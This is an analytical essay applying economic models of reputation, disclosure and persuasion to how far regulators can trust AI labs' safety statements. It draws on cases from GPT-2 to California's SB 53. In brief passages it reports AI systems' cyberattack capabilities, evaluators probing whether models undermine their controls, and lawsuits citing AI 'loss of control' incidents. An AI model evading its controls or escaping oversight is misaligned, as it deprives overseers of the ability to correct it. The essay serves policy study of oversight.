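Labs talk about risk year after year, so listeners can compare what a lab said earlier with what happened. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies what listeners can learn from such a comparison when they are unsure of the speaker's motives. The speaker may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an opponent, who wants the reverse. Speakers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. But an opponent also has a reason to do this, because it can tell the truth on small matters to be believed on a large one, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

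### What five accurate statements prove

Suppose a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to be a friend or an opponent. A friend's statements are always accurate, and an opponent's are accurate 80% of the time. A friend is certain to make five accurate statements in a row, and an opponent has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of doing so. After five accurate statements, the probability that the lab is a friend is 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%. After ten, it is about 90%.

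A record of accurate statements raises the probability that the speaker is a friend only because opponents are sometimes inaccurate. If opponents were accurate 95% of the time on small matters, five accurate statements would raise that probability only to 56%. If they were always accurate, it would stay at 50% however long the record.

Now suppose the lab's next statement concerns something far more important, and an opponent would certainly lie about it. The regulator can trust the statement only as far as it believes the lab is a friend.

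| Opponent's accuracy on small matters | Chance that the next small statement is accurate | Chance that the large statement is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 75% |
| 95% | 98% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

When labs whose interests conflict with the regulator's take more care to be accurate on small matters, the regulator can rely more on a lab's next routine statement but less on its statement about a decisive matter.

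An opponent saves its lie for the largest matter because the gain from lying grows with the stakes, while the loss can't exceed the value of its future credibility. Suppose a lab that lies gains whatever is at stake but loses its credibility, which would have been worth 10 in future dealings. Lying about a matter worth 1 leaves the lab 9 worse off, but lying about a matter worth 50 leaves it 40 better off. Reputation therefore protects least against lies about the highest-stakes matters, such as whether a system is safe when releasing it would settle which company leads the industry.

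Concern for reputation can still make an opponent act like an ally for a long time. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a board fills a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. An abler one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board prefers and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preferences. For a single term, it would hire the safe candidate. For five terms, it hires the abler one, because even if he disagrees with the board, he does better by hiding it at first. A candidate who disagrees follows the board's policy for three terms, has an even chance of following it in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth.

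The board learns nothing about the man during the first three terms, since he would behave the same way whatever his preferences. Good behaviour in the fourth term raises the probability that he shares the board's preferences, but only from a third to a half. The board has still had at least three terms of good service. Likewise, a lab's long record of accurate statements may show that the lab has had something to lose, without showing what it will do when it has nothing to lose.

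Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret sources of intelligence, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind. One response is to let a speaker's word decide only small matters at first. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the stakes of a repeated cheap-talk relationship rise over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. This limits what a listener can lose early on and may expose impatient opponents. But a patient opponent can wait for the last and largest decision, and a regulator has little control over when a lab develops a system that could cause a catastrophe.

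### Lies that never enter the record

So far we have assumed that the regulator always finds out whether a statement was accurate. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller whose public score counts every honest admission of a defect but counts false claims only when someone detects them. Suppose a lab admits half of its safety problems and conceals the rest, and outsiders discover one concealment in five. For every ten problems, the record then contains five honest admissions and one exposed lie. The lab's score settles at five out of six, or 83%, although it has been honest only half the time.

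If one lie in five is exposed, a listener who knows that rate can correct for the undetected lies by counting each exposed lie five times. Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that when listeners do this, a seller gains nothing from managing its reputation and does best by either always being honest or always lying. Nobody knows the detection rate for AI labs, so a clean record could mean that a lab has been honest or that outsiders can see very little.

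Arcaklioglu and Eksin also find that a seller whose score changes slowly earns no more by building up credibility and then exploiting it than by holding it steady. The apparent conflict with Sobel arises because every sale in their main model is worth the same, so the seller has no large sale to wait for. When they make demand seasonal, the seller does earn more by building up credibility and then exploiting it.

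Honest mistakes make a track record even harder to interpret. Suppose a friend is accurate 95% of the time instead of always. After five accurate statements, the probability that the lab is a friend is 70%, and an error in the sixth reduces it to 37%. If friends never made mistakes, that one error would prove that the lab was an opponent. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that when insiders' information is noisy, an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Labs' knowledge of their own systems is noisy too, so a wrong safety assessment rarely proves bad faith.

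Even a proven lie may have few consequences. A listener could threaten to ignore anyone who has lied once, but if the liar is the only expert available, both sides would soon prefer to start talking again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) proves that agreements that survive this temptation always leave the listener worse off than the best outcome possible if punishments were never renegotiated. A lab knows that a regulator is in this position when the regulator depends on it for information about the lab's own models.

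### Honest advisers who hide what they know

Concern for reputation can also make an honest speaker less truthful. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but might be mistaken for someone biased towards one answer. She cares about her reputation only so that people will listen to her later.

Suppose an adviser reports whether a model is dangerous. The model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and her evidence is right 75% of the time. The regulator thinks she is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist who says "dangerous" whatever the evidence. If the honest adviser tells the truth, Morris's formulas give the following results once the regulator learns whether the model is dangerous.

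| What the adviser says | What turns out to be true | Probability that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | Dangerous | 43% |
| "Dangerous" | Safe | 20% |
| "Safe" | Either | 100% |

An honest adviser loses credibility by raising the alarm, even when she is right, because an alarmist would have raised it more often, and she gains credibility by saying "safe" even when she is wrong. With these numbers, an honest adviser who has evidence of danger would rather say "safe" if later decisions matter to her more than about twelve times as much as the current one, so the regulator can't take her reassurance at face value. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough, her current advice conveys nothing, even though she and the regulator want the same thing.

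A lab employee who fears sounding alarmist might therefore stay quiet about a minor warning sign so that colleagues will listen when a major one appears. An executive whom the public suspects of complacency may instead overstate a small danger to show that he takes safety seriously. If listeners suspect bias in both directions and the speaker can express many degrees of concern, Morris expects statements to cluster in the middle. A lab leader who calls the risks "serious but manageable" may believe it, or may have chosen the phrase because it sounds neither alarmist nor complacent.

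The distortion is strongest when the current decision matters least. An honest adviser should speak plainly about a catastrophe she thinks is close, since no later decision is likely to matter more. Opponents tell the truth on small matters to gain trust. Because honest advisers may shade the truth on those same matters to avoid losing trust, a record of small statements is even harder to interpret.

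A resignation changes the incentives again. In the last period of Morris's model, advisers have no reputation to protect, so the honest one reports her evidence and the biased one warns of danger whatever the evidence shows. A researcher who leaves a lab with a warning may be saying what he had long held back, but he also has less to lose by exaggerating, unless he hopes to become a commentator or campaigner.

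In Morris's model, concern for reputation can still help listeners. Fear of being found out leads biased advisers to give less biased advice, and listeners learn something about the adviser they are dealing with. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice. His result also depends on nobody being able to check the adviser's evidence. If she could later prove what she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her truthful.

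### Why extinction forecasts cannot build a record

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes that an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying 10% and 0.10 by saying 0%.

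This reasoning fails for human extinction, because scores can be calculated only if people survive. If they do, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The lowest forecast always gets the best score, however great the danger was. A forecaster who cared only about her record would therefore say 0% even if she believed 10%.

A stated 10% risk is also compatible with either outcome, and repeating a forecast every year adds evidence only slowly. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the risk of extinction at 2% a year and one who puts it at 0.1%. After 20 years without extinction, the listener should still give the more pessimistic forecaster a 41% chance of being right. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster also looks like a false alarm afterwards.

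Forecasts of smaller, more frequent events are easier to score. Suppose a lab gives each of 20 possible incidents a 10% chance of happening within a year, a critic gives each a 1% chance, and the incidents don't affect one another. If exactly two happen, that result is about 18 times as likely on the lab's figures as on the critic's. A listener who had thought both sets of figures equally credible should then be about 95% confident in the lab's. If none happens, the listener should be about 87% confident in the critic's.

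Listeners can also check claims about what a named model can do, forecasts of what future models will do by a given date, and promises with a visible result, such as Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators.

A good record on such claims is some evidence that a lab understands its technology. It is weaker evidence that the lab's extinction forecasts are reliable, because those depend on systems that don't yet exist and on how people respond to them. The lab may also have much more to gain by slanting its extinction forecasts.

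### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI withheld the largest version, citing the risk that people would use it for misleading news stories, impersonation and spam, and said it was not sure this was the right decision. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

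Critics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI's caution was probably excessive for that model, although nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to. It was also an early warning about where the technology was heading, since people later used more capable models to write spam, phishing emails and fake news articles. Listeners have little reason to give OpenAI credit for this, because almost any warning without a date can later count as early.

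OpenAI shouldn't lose much credibility over the episode either. If a lab withholds a model whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious misuse, and its estimates are right, nine out of ten of its precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. Only a long series of such decisions could show whether the lab was too cautious.

OpenAI's incentives then changed. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, the next model, through its own servers instead of releasing it for anyone to download. It gave safety as one reason, but keeping the model private also protected the new business. From then on, a decision not to publish a model was weaker evidence that OpenAI thought it was dangerous.

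### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was easier to check. The company said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from general release and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and reported that it was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, though it did not succeed in every attempt. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The result did support Anthropic's central claim that the model's abilities were a marked advance.

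This warning was therefore largely right about what the model could do. It is hard to know whether a general release would have caused serious harm, because access was restricted. Critics who call such warnings marketing are partly right, since this one also advertised the model, but that does not make the warning false.

The case adds little to Anthropic's reputation for honesty, because the company knew that outsiders would test the model, and even an opponent would have had good reason to be accurate. If an opponent would be accurate 95% of the time in such cases, one accurate statement raises the probability that Anthropic is a friend only from 50% to 51%. The test is good evidence about Mythos, but it does little to show whether Anthropic would be truthful about something that nobody else could test.

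### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The company pledged to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, but it dropped that pledge from the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

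Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that some of the safeguards it would need against the most dangerous models were very hard for a company to achieve alone, and that the US political climate had turned against regulation.

The questions about Anthropic's 2023 promise are whether the company meant it and what changed, since a promise isn't true or false in the way that a claim about a model is. Anthropic's reasons point to changed incentives. By 2026 the technology was more valuable, rivals were moving quickly, and governments had not made everyone else follow similar rules. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) analyse the general problem. When changing conditions reduce the value of a reputation far enough, a speaker may stop making sacrifices to maintain it.

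But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and it could have foreseen that a pause would hurt it most just when the pledge required one. A sceptic can reasonably say that the promise was too strong from the start. We can't tell from the public record whether Anthropic sincerely misjudged its future position or enjoyed the credit for a promise it never expected to keep.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly. A lab that quietly reinterpreted its safety rules would damage its public record less, because outsiders might never notice. If outsiders punish only open withdrawals, they give labs a reason to evade their commitments quietly instead.

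The change is most relevant to Anthropic's similar promises, such as Amodei's promise in November 2026 to stop if the company no longer believed that AI could be built safely. The 2023 pledge lasted less than two and a half years, so a listener should put less weight on the new promise, even while giving Anthropic credit for describing Mythos accurately.

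## Statements backed by tests or by penalties for lying

A regulator that can't learn enough from a lab's record can ask for evidence or penalize false statements. Evidence helps because what a lab can show depends on the facts, and penalties help by giving the lab more to lose from a false statement than from a true one.

### Evidence that a lab can hide but not fake

Suppose a lab always wants the mildest possible response, however dangerous its model is. Its statements alone would convey nothing about the danger. Now suppose the lab also has authentic test results that prove how strict a response the model warrants, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The lab can publish these results or keep them secret.

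If every lab kept quiet, the regulator would respond to silence with 0.5. Labs whose results warrant less than 0.5 would then gain by publishing. The labs still silent would average 0.75, so the regulator would respond to silence with 0.75, and labs between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too. The response to silence would rise to 0.875, then to about 0.94, and so on until every lab except the most dangerous had a reason to publish. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Kartik points out that a large conflict of interest leads to full revelation if the speaker can only withhold evidence, but to babbling if the speaker can freely lie.

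Labs will publish their results without being ordered to if the regulator knows that every lab has results and treats silence as a sign of bad ones.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why unravelling stops when the listener isn't sure that the evidence exists. Suppose a quarter of labs have no results, perhaps because they never ran the test, and can't prove that they have none. Among the other labs, those whose results warrant more than 2/3 stay silent. Half of the silent labs then have no results and warrant 0.5 on average, while the other half are hiding results that warrant 5/6 on average. The regulator's best response to silence is the average of the two, 2/3, so a lab whose results warrant more than that does better by hiding them.

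| Share of labs with results | Share of those labs that hide them | Response to silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 96% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 100% | Almost none | 1 |

Even if the regulator is 96% sure that a lab has results, one in six labs with results can gain by hiding them. The regulator therefore treats labs without results more strictly than their evidence warrants.

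An AI lab can test a model in many ways before release, and outsiders don't know which tests it ran. Medical regulators have the same problem with drug trials, so they require companies to register some trials in advance. Registration doesn't guarantee publication, but it lets readers see which results are missing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a count of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, only about 41% of which met the one-year deadline.

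### A test that the lab designs

A lab that must publish a test's result, good or bad, can still influence the regulator by choosing which test to run, as the job applicant Sally did when she picked her exam. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this choice in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

Suppose each new model has a 70% chance of being safe, and the regulator approves a model only if it is at least 90% sure that the model is safe. The regulator would reject every model without a test and approve 70% of them with a perfectly accurate one. The lab can get more models approved with a test that every safe model passes and about 26% of unsafe ones also pass. About 78% of models then pass, and 90% of those are safe, which is just enough for approval.

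No other test would win the lab more approvals, because the regulator's estimates after a pass and after a failure must average out to the original 70%. If a pass must raise the estimate to 90%, at most 70/90 of models, or about 78%, can pass.

Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a safe model and loses 9 from approving an unsafe one. These values explain why it requires at least a 90% chance that a model is safe before approving it. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, of which 700 are safe.

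| Test | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Regulator's average gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab's best test | 700 | 78 | 0 |
| Lab's best test if the regulator insists on 95% | 700 | 37 | 0.37 |
| Perfectly accurate test | 700 | 0 | 0.70 |

Failing the lab's test proves that a model is unsafe, and passing raises the regulator's estimate that it is safe from 70% to 90%. Yet the regulator is no better off on average than if it had rejected every model untested, because the harm from the 78 unsafe models that pass cancels the benefit from the 700 safe ones. The lab has reported every result truthfully, but it has designed the test so that all the gain goes to itself.

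A regulator can keep some of the gain by demanding more certainty than it needs. If it requires 95% certainty that a model is safe, the lab has to choose a test that only 12% of unsafe models pass. This demand is hard to stick to, because a regulator that is 92% sure a model is safe would rather approve it than reject it. A legal standard that officials can't waive would help.

This calculation assumes that the regulator knows how often unsafe models pass, which it usually doesn't with AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. If half of unsafe models pass instead of 26%, a model that passes has only an 82% chance of being safe, and the regulator approves models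 that it would have rejected if it had known the true rate.

### Extra tests that nobody else sees

A lab may also run further tests in private and publish only the results it likes. Dai and colleagues study a sender who may do this after running one public test. The listener doesn't know how many private tests the sender can run.

In the example where the regulator needs to be 90% sure of safety, private tests need not change anything. A lab that has passed the public test already has approval, so it gains nothing from more good news. A lab that has failed can't recover, because the failure proved that its model is unsafe. Dai and colleagues show that in cases like this one there is always an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as it would if it couldn't run private tests.

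But the lab can lose if the regulator has an intermediate option. Suppose the regulator bans a model if its chance of being safe is below 1/3, allows a limited release between 1/3 and 2/3, and allows a full release above that. Limited release is worth 2 to the lab and full release 3. A new model has a 25% chance of being safe. The lab's best public test passes all safe models and two-thirds of unsafe ones. A pass raises the regulator's estimate to exactly 1/3, so the lab gets a limited release 75% of the time.

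Now suppose half of all labs can secretly run a second test that settles whether their model is safe. A lab that has passed the first test will run the second and publish it only if it proves the model safe, since that turns a limited release into a full one. The regulator expects this, so it becomes suspicious of a lab that publishes only the first result. Half of the safe models would have come with proof, so a model without proof has only a 20% chance of being safe. The regulator bans it, and the lab's original plan fails. Dai and colleagues prove that in this example, no equilibrium is as good for the lab as what it could achieve if everyone knew it had no private tests.

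The damage occurs because the regulator is uncertain about the number of tests, much as in Dye's argument. If the regulator knew that a lab could run exactly three private tests, the lab could run three uninformative ones and publish them all to prove that it was hiding nothing.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) goes further and lets all of the sender's tests be private. It finds that the sender can often do as well as with a single public test, provided that it can always run at least one. In the 90% example, suppose a lab is equally likely to be able to run a test once or five times, and shows the regulator a pass if it gets one. The extra attempts give an unsafe model more chances to pass, so the test must be harder. If an unsafe model has about a 10% chance of passing each attempt, it has about a 26% chance of passing at least once, averaged over the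 two cases. The regulator is again 90% sure of safety after seeing a pass, and approves 78% of models.

If a regulator suspects selective reporting, it should therefore want each published pass to be stronger evidence. In this example, a pass from a lab known to have run the test only once would make the regulator about 96% sure.

The two papers differ on what a listener may believe after unexpected evidence. Dai and colleagues assume that the listener always accepts conclusive proof, but in Arieli and Stewart's main result, the listener may disregard it if nobody was expected to produce it. The first assumption seems more realistic for AI regulation, since an official could hardly ignore a valid proof just because it was unexpected.

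Both papers also describe outcomes that are possible but not inevitable. If the number of private tests has no known limit, Dai and colleagues find another equilibrium, in which the listener assumes the worst about anything the sender hasn't proved. The sender then chooses a fully revealing test at the start. In the 90% example, the regulator would approve all 700 safe models and no unsafe ones, so it would benefit from a reputation for scepticism.

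### What outside evaluators would change

An outside evaluator can choose the test, rather than leaving that choice to the lab. If an evaluator designs a test that only 10% of unsafe models pass, the regulator approves 30 unsafe models in 1,000 instead of 78, and its average gain rises from 0 to 0.43. An evaluator who can read the lab's files also learns which tests the lab has run. The lab then can't pretend that a hidden result doesn't exist, so unravelling can start again.

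These benefits depend on whether the evaluator may publish what it finds. If the lab can veto the report, it can withhold the evaluator's results just as it can withhold its own. A right to describe the limits of the work is also valuable, because the evaluator can then report that the lab refused to show it certain evidence. Readers learn that the evidence exists without learning any trade secrets.

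In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

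Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would publish its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

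Other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. An evaluator that hopes for more contracts has its own bias, and a regulator should take that into account when weighing its reassurances.

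OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

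Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of this. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

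The restrictions on conversations make it harder for assessors to learn about tests or incidents that nobody has mentioned to them, and hidden evidence of this kind stops unravelling. Apollo has a partial remedy. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although checking this was a main purpose of the original proposal.

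Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI has started a more limited pilot. Both arrangements are voluntary, and both labs chose their evaluators.

A METR report of November 5 illustrates what evaluators can learn from deep access. In an 11-week investigation, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* says that this acceleration came from unreleased models. Outsiders who saw only released models could not have measured it properly. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work began well before the evaluators' programme and was separate from it.

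Lab leaders had already said that AI was speeding up their research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that the report led many people to expect faster progress, and he is surprised that they needed the report to convince them. Their reaction was reasonable, because a claim that might have been marketing deserves more weight once an outsider has checked it against internal data.

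McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR said that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers know here that the evidence exists, but they can't assume the worst about it, because a lab might redact harmless passages for the same reasons. Suppose 20% of passages are damaging and the lab redacts all of them, along with 30% of the others to protect its secrets. A redacted passage then has about a 45% chance of being damaging. METR has seen the originals, so readers can learn more from its view of what the redactions conceal than from the redactions themselves.

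### What happens when lying has a price

Where nobody can produce proof, a penalty for lying can still make statements informative. Kartik adds such a penalty to the Crawford–Sobel model.

A lab that wants a response 0.3 stricter than its evidence warrants would convey nothing through cheap talk. If the lab also incurs a penalty equal to the square of the difference between its stated figure and the truth, overstating by 0.2 hurts it as much as a response 0.2 away from its ideal. Solving Kartik's model with these numbers gives the following pattern.

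| Response the evidence warrants | What the lab says | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Anything from 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The regulator knows how much labs exaggerate and corrects for it. A lab can't gain by being honest, because the regulator would correct its statement too. If a lab at 0.5 said "0.5", the regulator would take it for an exaggerating lab at 0.26. So the lab bears the penalty for lying without getting a stricter response in return.

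With cheap talk, the regulator couldn't correct for exaggeration by discounting claims, because a lab could always offset the discount by making a stronger claim. With penalties for lying, each increase in the claim adds more to the penalty than the last, so labs with less alarming evidence stop sooner. But the scale ends at 1, so labs with the most alarming evidence all make the strongest possible claim, and the regulator can't tell them apart.

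These statements remove about 94% of the regulator's uncertainty, compared with none when lying carries no penalty. If the penalty is only a quarter as large, all labs above 0.2 say "1", and the share of uncertainty removed falls to 49%. As the penalty becomes very large, the labs in Kartik's model come close to telling the truth.

The pattern reverses for a lab that wants a laxer response. With the larger penalty, every lab whose evidence warrants a response below 0.4 says that there is no danger. A regulator that hears this claim should respond with 0.2, not 0.

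### California's ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, penalizes labs for certain false statements. It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

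The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

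Penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exemption.

A $1 million fine is very small for the largest labs. OpenAI, with reported annualised revenue of $50 billion, takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. Suppose a misleading safety claim lets a lab release a model one day earlier, and the model earns $10 billion a year. The extra day brings in about $27 million. If the lab has a one-in-ten chance of paying the full $1 million, its expected fine is $100,000. Under the old maximum of $10 million, the expected fine would have been $1 million, still too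 little to deter the claim.

The law also doesn't specify whether a claim that appears in ten documents counts as one violation or ten. Because fines are capped, a lab whose lie already carries the maximum fine pays nothing extra for a bigger one. In Kartik's model, each further exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the last, and this increase lets the regulator tell labs apart.

A lawsuit may still hurt a lab far more than the fine. Lawyers could obtain internal documents and compare them with what the company said in public, which is how regulators exposed the stock analyst Henry Blodget. The law also makes detection more likely, because it forbids developers to prevent employees who work on these risks from reporting violations to the attorney general, or to retaliate against those who do.

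The ban works best for claims that can be checked against records, such as whether a lab ran a test or followed its own rules. It is hard to enforce against forecasts, because a lab leader who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, or at 0.1%, can usually point to some reasonable argument for the figure, and a prosecutor would struggle to show bad faith. As written, the ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurances, so in principle it could make both warnings and reassurances more credible.

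### Whether the rule encourages silence

One objection to banning false statements is that labs may say less. Lawyers often advise deleting a sentence that they worry is misleading. If enough honest labs stay quiet for this reason, silence becomes less suspicious, and labs with bad results can more easily withhold them. In the example based on Dye's argument, if fear of lawsuits raised the share of labs with an innocent reason for silence from 25% to 50%, the share of the other labs that hide their results would rise from 33% to 41%.

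SB 53 partly answers the objection by making it a violation for labs to stay completely silent on some subjects. Before or when releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

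But the required summaries can be brief. Labs may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The public can't use California's public records law to obtain the reports on internal use, so only officials see them. A lab leader's essays and interviews remain voluntary, and the objection applies most strongly to them. Labs could become more reliable about their test results but vaguer about the dangers they expect.

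The law also lets labs design much of the testing. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model is dangerous, and must then follow it. This resembles Bayesian persuasion, because the lab commits in advance to a test of its own choosing. Enforcement can make labs report their results truthfully, but a lab could follow its framework exactly and still use a test that many dangerous models would pass.

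### Why investors punish omissions more than exaggerations

A lab that sells shares faces much larger claims from investors than from California, but investors' claims mostly arise when the lab has understated a danger. Suppose its shares would be worth $80 if buyers understood a serious risk, but the lab doesn't disclose the risk and sells them for $100. When the risk becomes known, the price falls to $80, and the buyers can sue for the $20 a share they lost.

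If the company instead exaggerates the risk, it might sell shares worth $100 for $80. The buyers gain $20 when the fear proves unfounded, so they have no loss to recover. The company and its existing owners lose that $20, which is a reason not to exaggerate to investors, but only if investors believe the exaggeration. Adding one more remote danger to a list as long as the one in Anthropic's prospectus barely changes the share price.

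Warnings don't always protect a company from liability. A court may find it misleading to describe something as a possibility when it has already happened, so a lab that had suffered a serious loss of control would take a legal risk by warning only that one might occur. Investors' lawsuits also deter lies only about dangers that would leave investors able to sue and courts able to rule, so a false statement about a costly accident could lead to damages, but one about extinction never would.

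In Kartik's terms, the cost of lying is high for a company that leaves a real risk out of its prospectus and low for one that overstates a risk, so investors learn more from a missing warning than from one that is included.

### Enforcement in 2026

California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These accusations concern OpenAI's conduct, so the case isn't clearly a test of the ban on false statements. But it shows that the state is willing to take a leading lab to court, which should make other labs think it more likely that they would have to defend a misleading claim.

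The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe into AI labs, according to Tom's Guide, and a commission official confirmed this to Reuters on September 30. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include labs that make false claims about safety. An open investigation isn't a finding that any lab has deceived anyone. Even if it ends without a case, it may make labs more careful about what they say, though some will do so by saying less.

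Congress could weaken or remove the California ban. SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't override the state's rule. A federal law of the kind Amodei called for in November might override it if Congress wrote that law to replace state laws. Labs' statements would then be less reliable unless the new law also punished false ones.
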